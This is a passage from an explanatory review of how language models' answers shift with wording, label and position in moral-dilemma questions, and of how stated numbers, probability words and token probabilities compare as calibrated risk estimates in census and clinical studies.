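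The ratings were fairly stable. For a typical dilemma, *θ* varied between versions with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Across the dilemmas, each configuration's stance ranged over at least 1.35 of the 2 points available. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rated the act in a Robin Hood dilemma at −0.84 and the act in an assisted-suicide dilemma at +0.59, so a variation of about 0.12 wouldn't reverse their order.

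Huang summarises this with a generalisability coefficient, here the share of variance that reflects real differences between dilemmas and would recur with another version of the question. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. The coefficient is useful because a small spread between versions can be misleading on its own. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model that Huang tested separately, rated nearly everything close to the middle of the scale. Its ratings hardly changed between versions or between dilemmas, so its coefficient was only 0.28.

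In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between versions of the question came from real differences between the versions, and only 10% from sampling noise. Asking one version many times would therefore measure the answer to that version precisely but miss most of the uncertainty. Wording accounted for about 45% of the differences between versions, which end of the scale meant approval for another 20%, and particular combinations of the two for a further 25%. The number of points on the scale accounted for only 2% to 3%.

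So the models do seem to have stable relative judgments about these dilemmas. Their ratings also broadly match what they write when they can answer freely.

### Word, position and verdict

Huang presented the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Reversing the order changes which word a bias towards the last option favours, but it doesn't change a bias towards the word "no". Averaging the bias over both orders therefore gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between the orders gives the effect of position.

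With the answers in the usual order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the answer words and −0.21 from their position. It said "yes" less than 5% of the time, when it should have done so half the time. Reversing the order made the two effects partly cancel, but more than half of the bias remained (−0.49), and the model said "yes" about 25% of the time.

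That still leaves the word mixed up with the verdict, because "no" always rejects the proposition in the question. Huang separates them by replacing the words with letters and changing what the letters mean. This table shows what three imaginary respondents would answer:

| Question | Meaning of the letters | Approves of the act | Always picks A | Always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
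| Approve? | A = no, B = yes | B | A | B |
| Oppose? | A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Oppose? | A = no, B = yes | A | A | B |

Each respondent produces a different pattern, so averages over the four rows can be used to distinguish them even if a real model is a mixture of all three. Huang also presents each version in both orders, which makes eight versions and again isolates the effect of position. Any consistent model should give affirmative answers to half of the eight, whatever it thinks of the act. Huang calls any deviation from one half verdict attachment, meaning a lean towards affirming or denying regardless of what the question proposes.

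When Sonnet 4.5 answered with letters, it had almost no verdict attachment (0.04), so its tendency to say "no" came mainly from the word itself rather than a reluctance to affirm things. But it favoured the letter B by 0.40.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had nearly the opposite profile. With "yes" and "no" its bias was only −0.08, which most tests would count as balanced. With letters and no reasoning, it usually affirmed what the question proposed. Its verdict attachment was +0.42, which means about 71% of its answers were affirmative. The result was almost the same when Huang replaced the letters with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) or with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

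These are the results with letters for some of the configurations. A positive figure means a pull in the direction the column names, and only Gemini was reasoning:

| Model | Towards affirming | Towards the letter B | Towards the last option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
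| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The effect of an answer label may not be a fixed amount that can be added to the other effects. Two opposite tendencies in Luna, one towards affirming and one towards the word "no", would explain the −0.08 if they cancelled out when the answer is yes or no. But Huang also used a more word-like pair of labels, and there Luna leaned towards the affirmative label while the Claude models leaned towards the negative one. A simple tendency to favour negative words doesn't fit Luna's result.

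### How easy dilemmas hide the bias

The figures so far are averages over the dilemmas, and a model's bias can't show on a dilemma where it is certain. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use to turn a continuous score into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

*p*(±) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)).

Here *θ* is the stance from the ratings. The offset *m* is how far the wording shifts the model along its own moral scale, towards "yes" when *m* is positive and "no" when it is negative. The width *s* measures how gradually the model goes from rejecting to endorsing as its stance changes. A model with a small *s* switches abruptly near a stance of zero, while one with a large *s* gives mixed answers over a wide range of stances.

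Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. At a stance of 0, the two wordings give endorsement rates of 73% and 27%, so the bias is 0.46. At a stance of 0.8, they give 99% and 95%:

| Stance *θ* | *p*(+) | *p*(−) | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The model is equally susceptible to the wording in every row, but it would look almost consistent on a test of easy dilemmas and unreliable on a test of hard ones.

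Which dilemmas count as easy also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash has a stance of at least 0.85 in either direction on ten of the 18 dilemmas in Huang's main comparison, while Sonnet 4.5 has a stance that strong on only one. Even if the two models were equally susceptible, with *m* = *s* = 0.2 for both, the formula would give an average bias of about 0.14 for Gemini and 0.27 for Sonnet because their ratings differ. Gemini's actual biases were below 0.06, so it probably is less susceptible than Sonnet, but the raw averages exaggerate the difference in susceptibility.

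The formula also helps explain why ratings can look stable when binary answers don't. In the first version of the study, Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning had offsets of −0.13 for position and −0.10 for the word, and its ratings varied between versions by about as much (0.13). A shift of that size barely changes a rating, but when the stance is near zero, it can change a "yes" into a "no". The inconsistency is then partly ordinary variation amplified by the forced choice. This can't fully explain the inconsistency of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose estimated offsets were several times larger than the variation in its ratings.

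The width *s* has to do with how firmly a model turns a stance into a verdict, rather than how randomly it picks its words. Huang checked this with two open models whose token probabilities are visible. The sampling temperature, which measures that randomness, was about 1 as expected, while *s* was between 0.27 and 0.30. When the models could reason, *s* fell by about half, but the way token probabilities turned into sampled answers didn't change.

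If *m* and *s* are properties of the model, they should predict its bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten more dilemmas, five of them about AI, and recorded the predictions before looking at any binary answers. The predicted average bias was −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, and the measured averages were −0.49 and −0.32. The formula predicted these averages well but individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, assuming the same average as in the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. The results therefore support the formula more as an explanation of why easy questions hide a bias than as a way to predict particular answers.

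### What reasoning reduces

Reasoning before answering often reduced the surface effects. Real-word labels had pulled Sonnet 4.5's answers 0.37 more strongly than arbitrary labels did, but this difference disappeared when the model had a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. Opus 5's preference for the letter B fell from 0.32 to about zero at its maximum reasoning setting.

Verdict attachment was more persistent. Luna's fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.32 at low effort and 0.23 at high effort. In GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 0.22 to 0.32 at low effort, then fell to 0.12 at high effort. In Nemotron 3 Nano, reasoning increased the bias in binary answers.

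A smaller offset doesn't always mean less bias on close calls. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning cut the offset for the word, *m*, by 59%, but the model also became more decisive, so *s* shrank too. The bias on an evenly balanced dilemma, where the stance is zero, depends only on the ratio of the two, which went from −1.11 to −1.21. By the formula, that would move the bias from about −0.50 to −0.54. Reasoning narrowed the range of vulnerable dilemmas but didn't help with the most closely balanced ones.

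Models may not reason even when a setting allows it. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99% of calls, and Sonnet 4.6 used none in 97%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. An unchanged bias in these configurations doesn't show whether reasoning affects the bias, because the models did almost no reasoning. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 656 reasoning tokens.

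### Are "approve" and "oppose" really opposites?

All of this assumes that someone who approves of an act doesn't oppose it. That is reasonable, but people can approve of something on balance and still object to part of it. A respondent with mixed feelings might answer yes to both questions, and one with no opinion might answer no to both.

Huang gives several reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results. When the models could answer in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of cases, so they almost always had a view. Also, by Huang's count, nearly all of the dilemmas are close calls for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. If indecision produced the "no" answers, both models should have given too many of them. But the effect of the words was −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and only −0.03 for GPT-5.4 mini.

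A more demanding test replaces the question altogether. Instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", Huang asked about one course of action and then about the other, the way Cheung and colleagues had. Seven of the 20 question pairs came directly from their materials, and Huang wrote or adapted the others in the same style. Three models without reasoning then repeated the whole set of binary questions:

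| Model | Measure | "Approve" and "oppose" | One action, then the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Overall bias, yes or no | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Overall bias, yes or no | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Bias averaged over both orders, yes or no | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Verdict attachment, letters | +0.42 | +0.13 |

The finding holds for the Claude models and becomes stronger. Luna's verdict attachment mostly disappears, and the remainder is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

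Luna's results moved by nearly the same amount with words (−0.26) as with letters (−0.29), which suggests that the change came from the question rather than the labels. Luna may be more likely to say that it both approves of and opposes an act than to say "yes" to two incompatible actions. If so, its +0.42 reflects how it understands "oppose" more than a general habit of agreeing. In a dilemma where both actions do some harm, a model might also tend not to say "yes" to either, which would explain why all three models moved towards "no".

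A simpler check used only the original closing question and its rewording. Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to both more often than "yes" to both, by 86 percentage points. The difference was 58 points for Haiku 4.5 and 33 for Luna, although Luna's figure is uncertain because its answers to an unchanged control question also shifted between the two rounds of testing. Some later models clearly still show the inconsistency that Cheung and colleagues found in models from 2024.

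### How the study's conclusion changed

The full title of the first version ends with the claim that the bias does not reflect "shifts in moral judgment". That version compared fewer models, and none of its commercial models showed an appreciable attachment to a verdict when the answers were labeled A and B. Only the Claude models had a large yes-no bias, which could be separated into a preference for a word and a preference for a position. The conclusion was that the bias comes from how the answers are printed, not from a tendency to reject things.

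The revised version added Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and several newer and older Claude models. Results for the original models still mostly fit the first conclusion, but Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5 lean towards affirming when the answers are letters, so one explanation no longer fits all the models. In 20 of the 23 configurations, at least one kind of bias remained after correcting for the number of comparisons. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high effort.

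Successive models from one company can also differ in the kind of inconsistency they show. With the word-like labels mentioned above, the pull towards the negative label fell steadily, from 0.60 in Sonnet 4.5 to 0.39 in Sonnet 4.6 and 0.21 in Sonnet 5. But verdict attachment with letters went from 0.04 to −0.01 to 0.26 across the same three models, so a correction tuned to Sonnet 4.5 would be wrong for Sonnet 5.

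Some of the individual figures are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Sonnet 4.5's −0.91 is based on 43% of the planned sets of matching questions, because Huang used only sets in which every answer could be scored. For the letters, its results come from only 11 dilemmas. The main comparison leaves out two of the 20 dilemmas, both about a vet, because some models refused to answer them. The confidence intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because each comparison has at most 18 dilemmas. In a simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average and 63% in the worst case.

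The scoring rule also caused problems. Haiku 4.5 often put a formatting character before its chosen plus or minus sign. A strict program could read only 12% of these answers, while one that ignored the formatting could read 97.5%. With Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, the strict program could read more of the answers on dilemmas where the model had a strong stance, so discarding the unreadable answers would have removed many of the cases where bias is easiest to see.

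### Does the average describe a view?

Averaging over a flip pair cancels the bias, but the average may not describe anything the model does. In the example with 90% and 30%, the average endorsement is 60%, which suggests mild support for the act, although the model didn't give mild support in either wording.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a version of this problem in moral rankings. The researchers showed five models pairs of short stories, each about violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not hurting someone physically. The model had to pick the worse violation, and the researchers read its token probabilities. They then checked whether the choices formed a ranking. If a model judges physical harm worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, it should also judge physical harm worse than disloyalty.

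Each of the five models received six sets of stories, graded by severity. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations, then as the second least bad when the order was reversed. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in three of its six sets.

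When the results were averaged over all sets and both orders, four of the five models ranked physical harm at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Most people in an earlier study also put those two at the ends. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Some mismatch is expected because a model may reasonably rank the principles differently when the stories are milder, but that doesn't justify the changes caused by order alone.

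This doesn't contradict Huang's result about ratings. Wasson and colleagues used forced choices without reasoning, where order effects are likely to be strong, and their two story orders can't show which other features matter. A different method also supports the stance Huang reports for each dilemma, because the ratings and the averaged binary answers usually rank the dilemmas similarly. An average is easier to trust when another format gives the same result. Without a matching result, a researcher should also report the separate answers.

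### Where the lean comes from

The first version of Huang's study avoided the term "acquiescence" because the models seemed to be influenced by the printed words and their order rather than by a tendency to agree. Luna's answers with letters come closer to acquiescence, at least when the questions use "approve" and "oppose". Braun's yes-or-no questions can't distinguish a bias towards a word from a bias towards the verdict it expresses.

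Language also mattered in Huang's tests, as it did in Braun's study. Qwen 3.6, a small open model, had almost no bias with the English words "yes" and "no", but a strong one with the German (−0.67) and Chinese (−0.50) words. Nemotron 3 Nano leaned towards "no" in English and towards "oui" in French. If models were reacting only to the meaning of the words, translation shouldn't have this effect. Huang suggests that models pick up these leanings from their training text.

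The last study by Cheung and colleagues suggests that the biases arise at a later stage of training. As Dolan describes it, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text; the version Meta fine-tuned as a chatbot; and Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, additional training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Cheung and colleagues attribute the biases to training the model to behave as its company and users think a good chatbot should.

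That is plausible, because companies train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and declining means saying "no". But the comparison covers a single model family and doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning matters. Under the logistic formula, fine-tuning could also expose a lean that was already there by making the model more decisive. If the pretrained model has a much larger *s*, its answers will depend only weakly on anything, including the wording. With the same offset of 0.2, increasing the width from 0.2 to 2 would reduce the bias at a stance of zero from 0.46 to 0.05. To tell whether fine-tuning creates the lean or exposes it, researchers would need to estimate *m* and *s* for the same model before and after fine-tuning.

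## Do models give the same risk in numbers, in words and in token probabilities?

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a researcher who gets different verdicts in two formats can't tell which is closer to the truth. Predictions are easier to check. If a model estimates the chance that a patient will develop diabetes, the researcher can check old medical records to see whether the patient did.

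A researcher can get a risk estimate from a model by asking for a number, asking it to choose a verbal probability, or asking a yes-or-no question and reading the token probability of "Yes". These estimates often disagree, and one can be better than another in some respects but worse in others.

### Calibration and ranking

Risk scores are calibrated if events happen as often as the scores imply. Of all the patients with a score of 0.3, 30% should develop the disease. If *Y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then for every score *r* that the model gives,

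P(*Y* = 1 | score = *r*) = *r*.

Few patients have exactly the same score, so researchers usually sort the scores into ten bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the difference between the average score and the share of cases where the event happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, and a perfect result is 0.

A well-calibrated score may not distinguish high-risk cases from low-risk ones. If 30% of patients develop diabetes, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor decide whom to treat first, because it doesn't rank the patients. The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random case where the event happened has a higher score than a random case where it didn't, counting ties as half. An AUC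 of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, because only the order matters, but it would make a well-calibrated model underestimate the risks.

This invented example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. A model estimates whether four people earn more than $50,000:

| Person | Earns more than $50,000 | Token probability | Stated number |
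|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| Cal | No | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Dee | No | 0.81 | 0.2 |

The token probabilities rank both high earners, Ana and Ben, above both low earners, Cal and Dee, so their AUC is 1. But they are much too high for Cal and Dee, averaging 0.83 when the true share of high earners is 0. For Ana and Ben, they average 0.95 and the true share is 1. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, (0.83 + 0.05)/2 = 0.44.

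The stated numbers are much better calibrated. Two of the three people with a score of 0.6 are high earners, a share of 0.67, so their score is off by only 0.07. Dee's score is off by 0.2. The average error, weighted by the number of people, is 0.10. But Cal now ties with Ana and Ben. Of the four pairs of a high and a low earner, two are in the right order and two are ties, so the AUC falls to (2 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.75.

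### Stated numbers and token probabilities

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reports this pattern in real data, from tests of 17 models on US census records. In the main task, the model saw ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000.

In one format, the model chose between A and B, and the researchers read the token probabilities of the two letters, averaged over both orders of the options. In the other, it stated a probability between 0 and 1. These are some of the results for instruction-tuned models, which companies have trained to follow requests:

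| Model | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated number | AUC, token probability | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Across five prediction tasks, most instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they stated a number, with Yi 34B as the main exception. AUC generally fell slightly on four of the five tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that ties may explain this, because each model used only a few different numbers. Rounding the token probabilities to equally few values would test this directly.

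The token probabilities were poorly calibrated. Base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, gave probabilities close to 0.5, while instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 0.22, although both had an AUC of 0.86.

A model can show this kind of overconfidence without misjudging the odds. If 70% of people with a certain profile earn more than $50,000 and the model must choose between two answers, the best choice is "more than $50,000" every time. A model trained to give the best answer would put nearly all its probability on that option, even if it could state the 70% correctly when asked.

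When the answer is a risk label, its token probability also depends on the risk threshold the model uses. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had four models label 768 patients as being at HIGH or LOW risk of diabetes. The prompts varied the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. By the usual threshold rule, if a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, HIGH is the right label for any risk above 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad, HIGH is right only above about 95%. The token probability of HIGH should therefore change with the relative harm, even if the patient's risk stays the same.

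The models mostly failed to adjust correctly. Across four models and three phrasings of the costs, the probabilities moved in the right direction for both kinds of error and in the right order in only 2 of the 12 combinations. So a researcher can't infer the risk from the label by assuming that the model applied the stated costs. The models did have usable information about the risk, since a simple classifier that read their internal activations could rank the patients with an AUC of up to 0.83, about as well as conventional statistical models do.

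### What the model has already written

Many current models reason before they answer, which can make token probabilities almost useless as risk scores. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the answer they favoured ranged from 0.5 to 1. When gpt-oss-120b wrote out its reasoning first, that probability was at least 0.9998 for every patient.

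The reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, in 72% of gpt-oss-120b's texts and 44% of Qwen3-14B's. After a statement that the patient is likely to die, "Yes" is the only natural next word, so its token probability reflects that statement more than the patient's condition.

One way around this is to generate several answers and count them. Jang and colleagues sampled ten answers per patient and used the share that predicted death as the score. For gpt-oss-120b, this gave an AUC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.24. Instructing the model to weigh the evidence for both outcomes reduced the calibration error to 0.21. But ten samples allow only eleven different scores, so many patients must get the same score.

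Jang and colleagues then trained a model to write a separate case for each outcome and to answer without stating a verdict first. On five sets of medical records, this reduced the average calibration error by 83% compared with the strongest earlier method based on language models. The training also used the patients' real outcomes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new format alone.

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt when the model doesn't reason. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied models' confidence in their own answers, which is different from the risk of an event but raises the same measurement problem. They tested five open models on questions from four datasets, making 20 settings. Each model answered a question and stated the probability that its answer was right. Kim and Kang then measured the token probability of that same answer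 after different prompts, including just the question followed by "Answer:" and the full prompt that had produced the answer.

| Measure of confidence | Average score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated number | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The stated number ranks answers better than the token probability measured after the bare question, but worse than the one measured after the original prompt. The two token probabilities have almost equal calibration errors on average, but the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt.

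Looking at each setting separately, Kim and Kang also found that the calibration errors of the token probability and the stated number differed by 0.304 on average after the bare question. Changing the prompt shifted that difference by 0.287, and in 8 of the 20 settings it clearly reversed which of the two was better calibrated. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, while the position of the word "Answer:" made little difference. A plain instruction to give only a short guess was enough to remove the stated number's average advantage in AUC.

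The stated numbers were not fully stable either. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer and asked only for a confidence rating, the rating was 11 percentage points higher if the answer used the dataset's standard spelling instead of another accepted one.

Kim and Kang mainly tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although the effect of the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion. They did not test closed models or reasoning. Still, their results make it hard to say in general whether stated numbers or token probabilities are better calibrated. Cruz and colleagues' comparison holds for their prompts, but another prompt could change the size or even the direction of the difference.

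### How models read probability words

When a model states a risk in words, the researcher first has to know which probability each word stands for. Petridis and colleagues compared the numbers 19 models gave for eleven probability expressions with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as people's did, and almost exactly matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

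The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and about 37 among people. The human average may describe few people, though, because they tend to split into two groups, one reading "possible" as close to 0 and the other as close to 50.

The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable". This made their answers more coherent than people's in one way. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, their probabilities should add up to 100, and they added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

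Asking for an explanation didn't remove the upward shift, and sometimes it caused new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano gave some answers near 0 for "impossible", but also some of 50 and one of 90, apparently after reversing the scale. In one explanation, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was judging how likely someone was to type that exact prompt. Several newer models' answers for "possible" also varied more, perhaps because explaining the word brought out both of its meanings.

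These tests used the words on their own. In medicine, some of the same words have official definitions. European Commission guidance reserves "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of patients. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what such words mean, and their average answers for "common" ranged from 16.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 65.5% for Gemini 2.0. The average for "possible" was 30%, well below the 51% in Petridis and colleagues' study, although the models and prompts differed. In the medical study, anxious wording or a more severe condition significantly changed the answer in 33 of 40 combinations of chatbot and word, which is more direct evidence that context matters.

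A model's own probability for an event can also change how it interprets words such as "likely". In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker calls a statement "likely", "possible" and so on, and asked them to estimate how probable the speaker thinks the statement is. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, as with "her boss has two pets", seven of the models were closer to the typical human answer than individual people were on average.

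With general-knowledge statements, the models' own knowledge affected their answers. The six best models gave the same probability expression a number 7 points higher on average when the statement was true than when it was false. The difference for people was much smaller. For "possible", the models' difference reached 49.5 points. "Possible" hardly narrows down the probability, so the models may have relied on their own view of the statement. The models date from 2024, and Petridis and colleagues did not repeat this part of the test on newer ones.

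A fixed table that converts a model's verbal risk estimates into numbers may be right for one topic and wrong for another.

### From a number to a word and back

A researcher can also check whether a model interprets probability words the same way it uses them. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase describing that probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model which number the phrase stands for.

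Suppose the starting number is 37 and the model outputs "unlikely". When asked later what number "unlikely" means, it outputs 20. The round-trip error is |37 − 20| = 17 points. We can't tell from this error which step went wrong, because "unlikely" could be a poor description of 37, or 20 could be a poor reading of "unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues compared the average error with simple baselines to judge whether it was large. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33.3 on average, but a model that returns 50 whatever the starting number has an average error of 25. A useful round trip should therefore have an error below 25.

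A model that has only a few phrases to choose from can't avoid some error. With *k* phrases, each must cover a stretch of the scale 100/*k* wide. The best number for a phrase is the middle of its stretch, and the average distance from the middle is a quarter of the width, or 25/*k*. With five phrases, even a perfectly consistent model would be off by 5 points on average.

Each model made 150 round trips. These are some of the results:

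| Model | Different numbers returned (*k*) | Unavoidable error (25/*k*) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models had an average error above 25, though an error that large doesn't always mean the answers were random. Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's starting and final numbers 5,000 times to see how small the error would be by chance. GPT-5.4 nano's real error was clearly smaller than in the shuffled data, so its final numbers depended on the starting ones. Mistral 7B's error was indistinguishable from chance.

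The estimate of unavoidable error is probably too low for models that convert phrases to numbers inconsistently. If a model converts "unlikely" to 15 in one query, 20 in the next and 30 in another, *k* includes all three numbers even though the model used only one phrase.

A small round-trip error also doesn't guarantee that anyone else will understand the model. If a model described 37 as "likely" and read "likely" as 37, its error would be zero, but a human reader would overestimate the risk.

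### Choosing a phrase for a forecast

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* examines in more detail how models turn numbers into words. Each prompt contains 100 probability estimates, simulated as if they came from a forecasting program. The language model picks one of seven phrases for how likely the event is, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It then picks one of seven other phrases for how certain the forecast is. Nine models did this in six contexts: floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the northern lights.

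Most of the models repeated their descriptions reliably, but the descriptions weren't always accurate. The study's "calibration" score mainly measures whether higher probabilities get stronger phrases, with 1 as the best possible score. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.96 for repeating its likelihood phrases but only 0.18 for calibration. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for repetition and 0.96 for calibration. It also used the phrases in much the same way as published reference scales, with an average error of 8 percentage points.

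No model scored above 0.40 for the certainty of the forecast, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly used a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The low scores come partly from the scoring rule, which multiplies the score for order by log(*n*)/log(7) for a model that uses *n* of the seven phrases. A model that uses three phrases can't score above 0.56, even if it never puts them in the wrong order.

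The simulated forecasts also gave the models little reason to use the whole list. Even in the vaguest forecasts, the estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have described them poorly.

In addition, the score compares the phrases with a hidden "sample size" used to generate the estimates, rather than with the visible spread of the numbers. When the researchers used the spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. The models' certainty phrases were still much less orderly than GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases, but the gap was smaller than the main result suggests.

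The researchers also tried putting two summary statistics in the prompt, the most likely probability and the sample size. This didn't improve the order for any model, although the scores varied less between contexts. They conclude that the difficulty is finding the right words, not summarising the data. That seems reasonable for likelihood. It is less clear how a model should use the summary to express certainty, because there is no obvious reason to call a sample size of 450 "somewhat certain" instead of "highly certain".

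### A percentage and a category in the same reply

In medicine, a risk category often has an exact numerical definition, so a percentage and a category can contradict each other. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, using 30 invented patients, each described in Portuguese and in English. Eleven models estimated each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke with SCORE2, a standard European formula, and put the patient in one of three risk categories. For the 20 patients the formula covered, the researchers checked whether the category matched the model's percentage.

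The study reports a match in only 37.5% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 85.7% of those from GPT-5, with the other models in between. The low figure is questionable. It represents 15 matches in 40 replies, but the study also reports that Sonnet 4.5 gave a percentage in only 18 of the 40. If the missing percentages were counted as mismatches, the match rate among replies that included a percentage was 15 of 18, or 83%. The same correction would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.5% to 93%. However, GPT-4o gave a percentage every time and still had mismatches in 10 of 40 replies.

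These contradictions may come from errors about the category limits rather than from two different estimates of the patient's risk. The limits depend on age, so the same percentage can be "high" for one patient and "very high" for another. The prompt didn't state the limits, and a model with the wrong limits would choose the wrong category even if it was fully confident in its percentage.

The models were very good at finding the relevant facts in the patient descriptions. When the researchers put those facts into the formula themselves and applied the correct limits, agreement with a panel of cardiologists rose for every model. Scores had ranged from 0.15 to 0.61 and now ranged from 0.85 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

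*Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (2026) found a similar gap between stating a rule and applying it. The Geneva score adds up points for nine findings to estimate the risk of a blood clot in the lung. The model gave the correct points for all nine findings in all ten attempts. But when it had to classify a patient's risk in a single word, it agreed with the score in only 42% of cases. Leaving out the findings the patient did not have, instead of listing them as absent, raised agreement to 63%. A one-word answer leaves no room to add up the points, and the model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction.

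### What happens to a fixed threshold

Many systems act when a risk score passes a fixed threshold. For example, a monitoring program might stop an AI agent if the estimated chance of damage is above 0.8. In the invented example about income, a threshold of 0.8 would flag all four people if the program used token probabilities, and nobody if it used the stated numbers.

Cruz and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of "more than $50,000". The token probabilities of the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.84, but only 37% of its predictions were correct because it gave almost everyone a score above 0.5. At the same threshold, switching from token probabilities to stated numbers reduced Yi 34B's accuracy from 72% to 48% and raised GPT-4o mini's from 74% to 78%.

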